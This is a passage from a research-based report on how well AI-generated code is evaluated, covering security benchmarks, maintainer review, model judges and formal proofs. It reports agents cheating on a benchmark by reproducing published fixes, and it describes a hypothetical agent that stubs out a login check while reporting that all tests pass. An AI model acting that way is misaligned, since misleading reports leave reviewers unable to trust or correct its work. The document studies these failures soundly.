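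These scores are imprecise. Endor Labs later found that its security scoring had wrongly passed some solutions and failed others, and that agents had cheated in ways its checks had missed. Hyrax reports confirmed cheating on 38 of the 200 tasks. In 33 of those, the agents reproduced the published fix from their training data. After the corrections, Cursor with GPT-5.5 still had the best security score.

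The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of model. *SecRepoBench* asks agents to fill in missing code in a real project. OpenAI's o3, an older model than GPT-5.5, passed the functional tests there 76.4% of the time and both the functional and security tests 53.5% of the time, so about 30% of its working solutions were insecure. The model may be able to see from the surrounding code which checks the project normally makes. The gaps of 3.5 points on CWEval and 61 points on SusVibes are both real, but neither would fairly summarize "AI-generated code".

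### Asking for secure code

Telling the model to write secure code helps somewhat, but the model may also add restrictions that break the program.

In one CWEval task, a function stores header values for a web request, and the attack inserts a line break into a value. A Qwen model, given general security advice and descriptions of some weaknesses, wrote code that rejected line breaks. But the code also accepted only a single language, such as `en-US`, in a header that permits a list, so it fails for anyone who requests two languages. Al Mamun and Uddin found that four of the model's five attempts blocked the attack but had this fault.

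Al Mamun and Uddin also gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, 48 of the CWEval tasks five times each. One prompt asked it to make sure the code worked, and the other asked for code that was also secure, without naming any weakness. With the second prompt, the joint score hardly changed, rising from 86.7% to 87.9%, while the functional score fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. They describe this as trading functionality for security.

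The second prompt was better than the joint score suggests. With it, programs that worked but were insecure fell from 18 of 240 to 2, while programs that did not work rose from 14 to 27. Func-sec@k counts the two failures as equally bad, but people usually notice and repair a broken program, whereas an insecure one goes into use. For a website that strangers can reach, most teams should prefer the second prompt.

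On SusVibes the effect was small. The prompts that produced the functional score of 57.0% and the joint score of 11.8% already included a general reminder about security. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger versions. In one, the agent first chose the likely weaknesses from a list, which raised its joint score to 14.5% but lowered its functional score to 50.0%. In the other, the researchers told the agent exactly which weakness to avoid, which no ordinary user could do. The functional score fell only to 55.4%, but the joint score rose only to 15.1%, or about six more tasks out of 186, so knowing the name of the weakness was evidently not enough to avoid it.

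Ilya Kabanov found something similar with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in a study that the security company Checkmarx paid for. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that an instruction to follow good security practice improved results by 1 to 8 percentage points on tasks in real projects. In several cases the model's plan included the right defence but its code did not. Asking for more reasoning halved the number of working solutions and did not improve security.

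Two steps that took more work gave better results. Without them, 24% to 36% of the solutions worked and were secure. The range was 43% to 49% when the model first had to write down how somebody might attack the feature, and 47% to 56% with a separate security review afterwards. The extra steps cost four to five times as much as writing the code alone. Many companies could afford that for such a large improvement, although about half of the tasks still failed. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding such flaws, benefits from that conclusion but says it did not design the tests.

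Small models may not be able to use a review at all. In *RiskyPy*, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) had two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, check their own programs for security problems and rewrite them. The share of programs that worked fell from 57% to 15% for one model and from 72% to 23% for the other. Because so many programs broke, fewer of them both worked and raised no alerts from the scanner Semgrep after the review than before it. Self-criticism had helped the much stronger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

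### What a passed security test rules out

A security test covers one weakness and usually a handful of inputs. The SusVibes tasks have on average 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests. A download function that passes every path traversal test may still let any visitor download any customer's files if nobody wrote a test for missing authorization. Unless the tests are too strict, func-sec@k is therefore an upper limit on the true share of programs that are both working and secure.

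Some failed tests also overstate the danger, because CWEval runs each function by itself. In a real project, `read_upload` might receive only names that another function has already checked, so the attack in the test could never reach it. The original would still be poor code, since the next programmer to call it may not know about the check.

Evaluators also have to write their attacks before they see the program, while a real attacker can study one server for as long as it stays online. BaxBench's attacks are the same for servers in all 14 frameworks, so they can't exploit a quirk in one server's code, such as a function that deletes `../` in a single pass.

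## What human reviewers find that tests miss

Functional and security tests depend on someone choosing the right inputs in advance, but a maintainer who reads a proposed change can notice a problem that nobody wrote a test for. Before accepting a change, maintainers judge whether it solves the original problem, whether it breaks anything else, and whether others will be able to read and modify the code later.

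### What a test suite can express

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides this judgement into six questions. The table shows how the benchmark checks each question, using criteria that come from maintainers.

| What the maintainer judges | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Runs hidden tests |
| Does it break existing features? | Runs the project's own commands |
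| Does it build, and does it follow the formatting rules? | Runs the project's own commands |
| Do the new tests detect the problem? | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does it leave unrelated code alone? | Limits which files and how many lines may change |
| Is it readable, and does it fit the project? | Has a language model compare it with written criteria |

No command can determine whether code is readable, because two programs can behave identically and still differ in how easy they are to change. In one FrontierCode task, a project wanted all of its warnings to go through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings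 will go to the file, and the rest will still appear on the screen.

Tests can also miss that a change solves the wrong problem, since they reflect somebody's idea of what the problem is. Lamb (2026), who maintains DataFusion, a program that answers database queries, describes this in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*. Much of the AI-generated code sent to the project is technically correct but solves a problem nobody has, or treats a symptom rather than its cause. For example, several contributors sent patches that each added a special case for one kind of query and introduced bugs that gave wrong answers elsewhere. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began designing a general solution. Lamb adds that code written by people often has the same faults.

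### METR's blind review

METR measured how often maintainers reject patches that pass the tests. In its March 2026 study, also the source of the one-in-27 figure for false rejections, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, and one on pytest, a tool for running tests. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

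The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they normally would, and accepted each one or requested changes. The projects' automated checks were not available for such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the models to write any.

METR did not tell reviewers which patches came from people, a sensible precaution because reviewers treat human and AI contributions differently. In a survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of reviewers were willing to accept tests that a person had added, without further explanation, if the automated checks passed, compared with 61.5% for AI-generated tests. The blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might recognise a model's style or remember a patch that the project had accepted years earlier.

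Maintainers also vary in strictness. To allow for this, METR included 47 of the original human patches. The projects had accepted all 47, but the maintainers in the study accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its corrected score would be 50%, because 34% is half the rate for human patches. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected.

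After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Without it, the gap was 35 points. These two gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the correction. By this calculation, maintainers would reject about four in ten passing patches even after the correction for their strictness. METR's summary gives the share as roughly half.

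The 24-point gap is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would make the gap 16 to 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where one person made all the decisions. The correction treats every rejection of a human patch as noise, although some of those patches may fall short of the projects' current standards. METR also tried a more lenient criterion, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met it, but the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

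Maintainers rejected patches that passed the tests for three main reasons. Some did not fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some were of poor quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could catch many of the patches that didn't work, as the studies of false acceptances found, but they would not catch poor style. How often each reason applied varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

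METR does not conclude that models cannot write acceptable code, because each model had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The evidence that acceptance is rising more slowly than test scores is weak. The estimated difference was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

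METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, found a similar pattern on harder tasks. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but its patches often had faults, such as missing documentation or untidy code, that would keep a project from merging them.

### Newer models and second attempts

The closest evidence on models from 2026 comes from Cognition's FrontierCode. Maintainers wrote its criteria beforehand and did not read each solution, so it is not a replication. Version 2.0 has 43% more essential criteria than version 1.0, and larger tasks than version 1.1. Between versions 1.1 and 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5% and Gemini 4 Argon's fell from 47.5% to 26.3%, which widened the gap between them from 7 points to 19. Models that score similarly under lenient review can therefore score very differently under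 strict review, although the larger tasks may explain part of the change.

Agents do better when people choose their tasks and can ask for revisions. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code. Projects merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the merged ones needed no further changes, so projects accepted about 46% of all the pull requests as submitted. These rates can't be compared directly with METR's figures, since the developers decided what to give the agent and which results to submit. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that agents' pull requests succeeded when the agent responded to reviewers' comments and moved towards what they wanted. METR's one-shot test therefore probably underestimates what a developer can get from a model, but it fairly measures what the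 developer gets without reviewing anything.

A merge is also weak evidence that a change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which agents tried to speed up a program. Nine produced no significant gain or slowed the program on the main workload, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs their tests didn't cover. In most cases the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was not evidence of an improvement. A reviewer could have discovered this by running the new tests on the old code, as FrontierCode does.

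Reviewers can miss security problems as well. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 73.5% of AI agents' attempts to reorganise existing code. Some of the merged changes introduced new alerts from the security scanner Bandit. Bandit has a record of false alarms, so not all of these alerts were real flaws, but the reviewers did not visibly discuss security before merging the changes.

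### What happens after the merge

If AI-written code is harder to maintain, projects should have to repair it more often. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed every line of code added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They recorded when somebody changed or deleted a line, and classified the reason.

Later changes affected agents' lines about as often as people's overall, but corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, were 49% more frequent for agents' lines. The statistical margin on that figure is wide, from 5% to 112%. The absolute difference is small, since bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's within 180 days of the merge. Agents' code also triggered serious alerts from the scanner Semgrep 1.51 times as often per line as people's code.

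Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, could not confirm the finding about corrections. They used a different set of 215 projects and about 854,000 lines, and found that the result depended on how they decided which changes were bug fixes. Agents' code received 32% fewer corrections than people's when they searched the descriptions of changes for words such as "fix", but 37% more when language models classified the changes. Neither difference was statistically significant. After allowing for classification mistakes, they estimated that about one change in four repaired a defect, in both agents' and people's code.

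The two studies contradict each other less than this suggests. The keyword search classified changes poorly, agreeing with human labels much less often than the language models did. A typical mistake was to count a change labelled "fix" that only tidied the formatting. The estimate from the language models was 37%, close to Xia and Miller's 49%. Agents' code may well need somewhat more repair, but the evidence does not yet establish this.

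How long code survives is an even less reliable measure of quality. Rahman and colleagues found that code from human-supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. This could be because the code was good or because nobody needed to change the files it was in. One pull request contained 41.7% of the lines from Devin, a more autonomous agent, so the result for Devin depended heavily on whether the researchers counted lines or pull requests.

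The study's firmest finding is that people made most of the later changes to agents' code. Their share was 87.7%, and it stayed above half under every counting method in the study. Any maintenance the code needs therefore falls mainly on people.

The effect on a whole project may take longer to appear. Xia and Miller report that He and colleagues (2026) studied 807 projects that had adopted the coding tool Cursor. Development sped up at first, but the code became more complex and triggered more scanner warnings, and this eventually slowed the projects down.

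### Programmers who trust the assistant too much

The person who accepts generated code is often the one who asked for it, and may judge it too kindly. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related tasks, such as encrypting text and querying a database. Some had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, and the others had none. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and took more care over their prompts wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities.

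Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *Lost at C* (2023). They asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, where memory errors are easy to make. Students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study by Asare and colleagues in which Copilot's code was not demonstrably worse than people's.

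The tasks may explain much of the difference. Most programmers lack the specialist knowledge that encryption requires, so they are poorly placed to notice a bad suggestion. Writing a shopping list program mainly requires careful memory management, which the students had to do with or without help. Both studies were small and used models now several years old, so neither gives a usable error rate for late 2026. Perry and colleagues' finding about confidence may hold up better because it concerns people's judgement, but their participants wrote code alongside an assistant. A developer who hands a whole task to an agent reads less of the code and could be more or less overconfident.

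### Summaries that leave out the problem

A reviewer usually reads the description of a change before the code, and when an agent makes the change, the model often writes both. The model can describe something that the code does not do, as with the merged fixes that were meant to improve speed but produced no significant gain.

A summary can also mislead a reviewer by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose an agent has to connect `read_upload` to a company's login system but cannot find the file with the connection details. It writes a stand-in that treats every visitor as logged in, then reports that it has added the login check and that all tests pass. A reviewer who relies on the summary would have no reason to look for the stand-in unless the summary mentioned the missing file.

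Long explanations can also hide a problem. Lamb asked one contributor to read the comments in a pull request and restate them in their own words. After a few rounds, the change had shrunk from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another change had more than 1,200 changed lines of tests and code, and it was hard to tell what it did. The version DataFusion finally merged had 191 lines and showed the new behaviour clearly.

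### More changes than people can read

Reviews this thorough take time, and the number of changes is growing faster than the number of people who can review them. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. The project now limits most contributors to three open pull requests at a time, so they have to choose the ones that matter most.

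Other projects have the same problem. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that the number of pull requests maintainers labelled "AI slop", a common name for low-quality generated contributions, peaked in May 2026. Maintainers usually closed them within three days, mostly without giving a reason. The reasons they did give ranged from failed builds to a feeling that the code looked AI-generated. Quick rejection saves time but may discard good code, and without a stated reason nobody can tell how often.

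Accepting changes without review has risks too. Xia and Miller found that for each additional 10 percentage points in the share of pull requests a project merged without review, later changes to agents' code were about 6% more frequent relative to changes to people's code. The result was barely statistically significant, and projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways, so it does not show that more reviewing would reduce later changes.

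Some maintainers have turned to AI reviewers. Lamb has noticed people approving pull requests apparently just because a coding agent had, and now often asks for changes before anyone merges them. Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer in 2025. Reviews of people's pull requests became faster, but bots' pull requests took longer to review and merge. The projects also received more pull requests, especially from bots, and their maintainers ended up with more work.

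## Judging code with other models and with proofs

Some projects now use AI reviewers called *model judges*, language models that read a program and give a verdict on it. A judge needs no hand-written tests and can assess qualities that tests cannot express, such as readability, but its verdict is only a prediction. Formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a program against its specification, are narrower and harder to set up, but a successful proof covers every permitted input. Model judges and formal methods both depend on the specification.

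### What a judge gets and returns

A judge model receives at least the task and the program, and assesses whether the program fulfils the task. Evaluators can also give it a list of criteria, as FrontierCode does for readability, or the results of running the program. They can ask it for a score, an explanation or a fix as well.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) gives an example of a judge at its best. Claude Haiku rejected a function that should compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It traced the inputs 35 and 21 to a call with 14 and 21, and showed that the next call would use the same two numbers. Its fix made the remainder, here 14, the second argument, and the repaired function passed its tests.

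Farrag had six current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, review 1,036 short Python and Java programs. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of those labelled correct. The rejection rate for programs labelled correct ranged from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna. Also asking for an explanation and a fix raised the average rejection rate for these programs to 16.0%.

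Many of these rejections were justified. Farrag checked the rejected programs against their written requirements and found dozens with real defects, such as Java versions in which large numbers overflow. With the labels corrected, the judges rejected 3.7% of correct programs when giving only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix. The search concentrated on rejected programs, however, so it could easily have missed defective ones that every judge accepted, and the 1.0% may be too low.

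In an earlier study of the same question, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models rejected an average of 42% of the programs labelled correct, and 61% when they had to explain and fix, by Farrag's calculation. Farrag's newer models rejected 15% and 20% under the same scoring. Some of the labels were unreliable, because the published tests for one of the three benchmarks never called the programs they were supposed to check.

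Even low error rates can produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 submitted programs are buggy. At the corrected rates, a judge that gives only verdicts would reject all or nearly all of the buggy programs and about 3 correct ones, so about a quarter of its rejections would be wrong. If the judge also gave explanations and fixes, about a third of its rejections would be wrong, but the developer would get about 9 fixes that pass the tests. Applying every fix automatically would be a mistake, because 29% of the fixes proposed for correct programs broke them or did not run.

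These were short functions with planted bugs. A patch that has already passed a large project's tests is harder to judge, and the 1.0% does not apply to it.

### Judges that respond to the wording

*Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested model judges on generated programs, repairs and tests. The judges were often accurate, but their verdicts shifted in consistent directions after small changes to the prompt, such as swapping the order of two candidates, attributing one to an authority, or making one description longer. A team that uses a judge to compare two models should at least swap the order and check whether the winner changes.

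Judges can also favour some authors' code over others'. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measures this by scoring each verdict and each test result as 1 for correct code and 0 for wrong code, then subtracting the test result from the verdict and averaging the differences for each author. A positive average means the judge is too generous to that author. An inaccurate judge can still average zero, because its errors can cancel out. For example, if five programs pass their tests and five fail, a judge that gets all ten wrong averages zero.

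Ratings of code quality can be compared only with people's opinions, not with test results. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) compared three model judges with one human annotator on 200 problems. The best judge, GPT-3.5, had a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.38 when ratings had to agree within one point, and 0.64 within three points. This is weak evidence about current judges, because the models are old and a second annotator might have disagreed with the first, but it suggests that small differences in a judge's quality scores mean little.

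### The same misreading twice

Suppose a user asks for a program that deletes uploads older than 30 days, and the model writes one that measures age from each file's last-modified date. Somebody uploads a photo from 2019, the server keeps the photo's original date, and the program deletes it that night. A judge that makes the same assumption about age will approve the program, and may give a clear explanation whose reasoning is valid under that assumption.

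Using a different company's model as the judge may help less than expected, because models tend to go wrong on the same tasks. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) collected programs from 12 models for 899 tasks with both functional and security tests. The task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the model that wrote it explained 6%. Every judge that read only the code did badly on tasks where the security tests enforced a limit that was not in the prompt.

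Running the program doesn't necessarily expose a shared misreading either. Farrag showed the judges what each program returned for the examples in its requirement. With the corrected labels, this lowered the share of correct programs they rejected by only 0.4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The examples in a requirement rarely include cases its author didn't consider.

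### Whether a model knows that its code is insecure

If a model could detect when its own code was insecure, developers could review only the doubtful programs. That requires *calibration*: about 80% of the programs it rates as 80% likely to be secure should be secure.

Siddiq and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next judge the security of their own code, using 100 Python tasks designed to elicit security weaknesses. After writing each program, the model stated the probability that the program was secure. On average, GPT-4o-mini's confidence was 46 percentage points too high, and about 14% of its programs passed both the functional and the security tests.

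The study also reports "False Trust", the share of all programs that the model rated at least 80% likely to be secure but that were not. For GPT-4o-mini it was 34%. The error rate among the confident answers alone must be much higher. Even if the model was confident about every secure program, the confident group would contain 34 insecure programs for every 14 secure ones, so at least 70% of it would be insecure. Another table in the study gives a False Trust of 17% for the same model and tasks, which would lower that minimum to about 55%.

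Part of the overconfidence comes from the scoring. The researchers told the models to assume the code worked, but counted every broken program as insecure. When they looked only at working programs, the calibration error fell by between 31% and 39%. It was still large, at 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini on a scale where 0 is perfect.

Confidence was even less useful for security patches to real projects, where False Trust rose to between 70% and 83%. These models are older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the exact figures are out of date. But a team that wants to skip reviews when a model is confident should first compare that confidence with the results of security tests.

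### Picking the safest of several programs

A judge might still be able to choose the best of several attempts. Rahman and colleagues built SPLASH for this purpose. An auditor model reads a finished program under two instructions, one to review it for security and one to review it for style. In both cases it must output the code unchanged if nothing needs fixing. SPLASH doesn't let the auditor write anything. It measures how probable the auditor finds each token of the existing program, and calculates:

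audit pressure = log(probability under style review) − log(probability under security review)

One of the programs was a calculator that passed the user's text to `eval`. The style reviewer gave the token after `eval` a probability of 51%, and the security reviewer gave it less than 1%, so the pressure there is at least log(0.51/0.01), or about 3.9. For a missing check, the pressure appears where the security reviewer would have inserted one, which in `read_upload` is probably just before the call to `open`. SPLASH adds up the positive pressure within each statement and chooses the program whose worst statement has the lowest total.

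The test covered 1,305 sets of up to six programs, each with at least one working secure program and one working insecure program. SPLASH picked a secure one in 74% of the sets, compared with 54% for a random choice and 56% for static scanners. However, asking the same auditor model a yes-or-no question about whether each program was vulnerable also gave 74%. On a smaller sample, SPLASH scored 77% and a GPT-5.6 Sol judge scored 68%, but the margins of error overlap.

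SPLASH's advantage over the yes-or-no question is that it also points to a line. It ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of insecure programs. On the smaller sample, GPT-5.6 Sol did better, with 70% to SPLASH's 54%.

Any such method works only if at least one of the candidate programs is secure. For 86% of the insecure working programs, every other working program the same model wrote for the same task at the same temperature was also insecure. Generating more programs and picking the best would rarely have helped in those cases.

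### Searching every execution up to a limit

*Bounded model checking* looks for a violation without choosing test inputs. The checker turns the program into a logical formula about its *states*, where a state consists of the current position in the program and the values of all its variables. For a limit of k steps, the formula is roughly:

start(s₀) ∧ step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ bad(sₖ))

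The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The formula is true when the program starts normally, each state follows from the one before, and at least one state breaks a rule. A program called a solver searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they are a *counterexample*, a specific run that breaks the rule. If none exist, no run breaks the rule within k steps.

Testing a function that adds two signed 32-bit numbers on every possible pair would take centuries, but a solver can quickly find a pair that fails, such as 2,147,483,647 and 1. Their sum is too large for a signed 32-bit number and typically wraps round to −2,147,483,648. Some checkers follow a program only up to a set limit, which matters most for loops. If a loop writes past the end of a ten-item list on its eleventh round, a checker that follows only five rounds will miss the error.

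In *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024), Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues ran the checker ESBMC on 331,000 C programs written by nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Pro 1.0. All of the programs compiled, and at least 62% were vulnerable by the study's definition. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that 51% of 112,000 programs written by GPT-3.5 were vulnerable. The later study removed the fixed limit on steps and let the checker run until it finished or ran out of time.

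The study uses "vulnerable" broadly. In its example, GPT-4 wrote a short program that adds two numbers entered by the user, and ESBMC reported three vulnerabilities: an overflow in the addition and two unsafe ways of reading input. These are real defects, but in an exercise that only its author runs, they are weaknesses rather than vulnerabilities. The same is probably true of many of the 62%.

The checker also misses whole classes of flaws. ESBMC's rules mostly concern memory and arithmetic. Tihanyi and colleagues explain that it cannot detect SQL injection or cross-site scripting because nobody has a general mathematical model of how databases and browsers interpret text. A C version of `read_upload` could pass, since opening the wrong file breaks no rule about memory.

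A reported violation can also be wrong if the checker models the surrounding software incorrectly. ESBMC replaces the C++ standard library with simplified models. *Decalage* (2026) ran ESBMC on C++ code from small language models and found that about 80% of the violations were inside those library models, not in the generated code. This doesn't refute the 62% figure, which comes from C, but it shows why somebody should inspect a sample of the counterexamples.

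*Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used the same tool on a much smaller set of programs. The study gave five models 67 tasks chosen to provoke bugs in C. About 48% of the programs failed the check and about 30% passed. The rest did not compile or gave no clear result, sometimes only because the model had written one function instead of a complete program. Ji and colleagues call their figures a rough upper bound on how much insecure code models produce. The choice of tasks supports that, but the tool cannot detect injection flaws, so the figures are not a true upper bound. Both studies are dated, since they tested models from 2024 or earlier.

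### Proving that a program is correct

ESBMC checks a program against built-in rules, which don't cover what the program is meant to do. In full verification, somebody writes the task as a formal specification and then proves that the program meets it. A language model can write the program, the specification and the proof. A proof checker such as Lean, which is also a programming language, then examines every step of the proof. It rejects any false step, whether the model made a mistake or bluffed, so nobody has to trust the model to get the proof right.

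A specification usually has a *precondition*, which defines the permitted inputs, and a *postcondition*, which defines what must be true of the result. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of removing the item at position k from a list. The precondition is that position k exists. The postcondition has three parts: the result is one item shorter, the items before k are unchanged, and the later items have each moved one position earlier. Positions count from 0, so removing position 2 from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 should give 1, 2, 4, 5. The result 1, 2, 4 breaks the first part, 2, 2, 4, 5 breaks the second, and 1, 2, 4, 4 breaks the third. Without the third part, a program that returned 1, 2, 4, 4 could still be proved to meet the specification.

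### An empty list is always in order

Sorting shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose a model has to write a sorting function and prove it correct, and the specification says only that the output must be in order. In Lean, this is enough:

```lean
def sort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem states that, for every list `xs`, each item in the output is less than or equal to all later ones. An empty list has no items to be out of order, so the proof takes a single step, and Lean accepts it. The proof is valid, but the specification does not require the output to contain the same items as the input.

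Some obvious repairs are also too weak. The table shows what a wrong program could return for the input 3, 1, 3.

| What the specification requires | Output it permits | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| In order | (empty list) | Throws everything away |
| In order, same length | 0, 0, 0 | Invents new items |
| In order, same values as the input | 1, 3 | Drops the repeated 3 |
| In order, same values equally often | 1, 3, 3 | None |

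Only the last specification requires the program to sort. It doesn't limit running time, so a program too slow to use could still satisfy it.

A test that sorts 3, 1, 3 would have caught the empty list, because the person writing it would give 1, 3, 3 as the expected result. It makes sense to run a few ordinary tests even on a proved program, since they check the specification as well as the code.

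### Proofs for a dollar each

Models have done much worse at writing proofs than at writing code or specifications. In 2025, Ye and colleagues tested models on Verina, a benchmark of 189 tasks in Lean. With one attempt at each, the best general model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks, a sound and complete specification for 52.3% and a valid proof for 4.9%. Results were similar on VeriContest, a larger Rust benchmark from May 2026 based on programming competitions. GPT-5.5 scored 92% on code, 48% on specifications and 14% on proofs, and succeeded at all three for 5% of the problems.

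By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had proofs for all 1,007 VeriContest problems (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). Their software translates the Rust program and its specification into Lean, and agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the proofs. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Most of the cheaper current models could also write the proofs. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its lowest effort setting, proved all fifty of the theorems that had taken Opus the longest.

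The jump from 14% to 100% has several causes. GPT-5.5 had one attempt, while the agents could submit each proof up to 40 times and read Lean's error messages in between. On the benchmark's original task, Opus 5.5 solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest known proofs when allowed up to ten attempts, but only 18 on the first attempt. Its training data may also have included published proofs in the original format, though no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

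The agents received finished specifications that experts had reviewed, and the software only restated them in another form. The result therefore shows that models can now prove programs of this size correct against a given specification, but not that they can write the right specification.

### Half the reference specifications were wrong

People get specifications wrong too. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 tasks adapted from HumanEval, in which a model must write a specification and prove it equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. When it appeared, the best system completed one task from start to finish. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three newer agents on it and found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed every finding and agreed.

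Fifteen of the 80 made the same mistake of joining two conditions with "and" where the requirement was an "if". For example, the requirement might be "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest item", but the specification is written as "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest item". When the list is empty, any result satisfies the requirement, but no result can satisfy the specification.

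Proofs often failed to expose errors in the specifications. Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications, most of which were too weak. In two other cases, it proved its own specification equivalent to the reference, but the proof was worthless because no program could satisfy either one.

Under CLEVER's own scoring, the best agent completed 59 tasks. When Sosso and colleagues accepted any reasonable specification and excluded four tasks with other defects, Claude completed 151 of 157 (96%). The agents decided which of their own specifications were reasonable, and the researchers inspected Claude's judgements, so the 96% depends partly on a model judge.

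### How far proof reaches in ordinary software

Most of these programs are single functions that turn an input into an output. *P³* (2026) describes Verina's tasks as textbook-style and adds a benchmark, Lean4Commit0, whose tasks come from real software libraries and require several functions to work together. Serbanuta and colleagues, whose company Asymptotic makes the verifier, have used it since June 2026 on Rust code for the Solana blockchain. They write that they do not yet know how much of their success will carry over to customers' code, for which somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

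Even on competition problems, the tools did not support everything that ordinary programs use. The researchers had to rework 27 of the 1,007 problems before they could translate them, for example by replacing text with lists of bytes or a decimal square root with a whole-number one. The proofs are about the Lean translation, not the Rust program itself, so the researchers checked that the two agree by running 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases. They found no differences, which is good evidence, but testing can miss differences on inputs that were not tried.

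`read_upload` would be harder to verify than most of these problems, although it has only three lines. A proof that it never returns a file from outside the upload folder would need a formal description of the file system, including `../` and links between files. It would also have to assume that nobody changes a link after the program checks the path and before it opens the file. If an attacker can do that, the function could return a file from outside the folder even though the proof is valid.

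### Where each method gets its specification

A model judge works from the user's own words, so its verdict depends on interpreting them as the user meant them. A bounded model checker uses a built-in specification, such as "never write outside a list", which is right for nearly every program but doesn't describe the task. Relying on a proof means assuming that the formal specification captures everything the user cares about.

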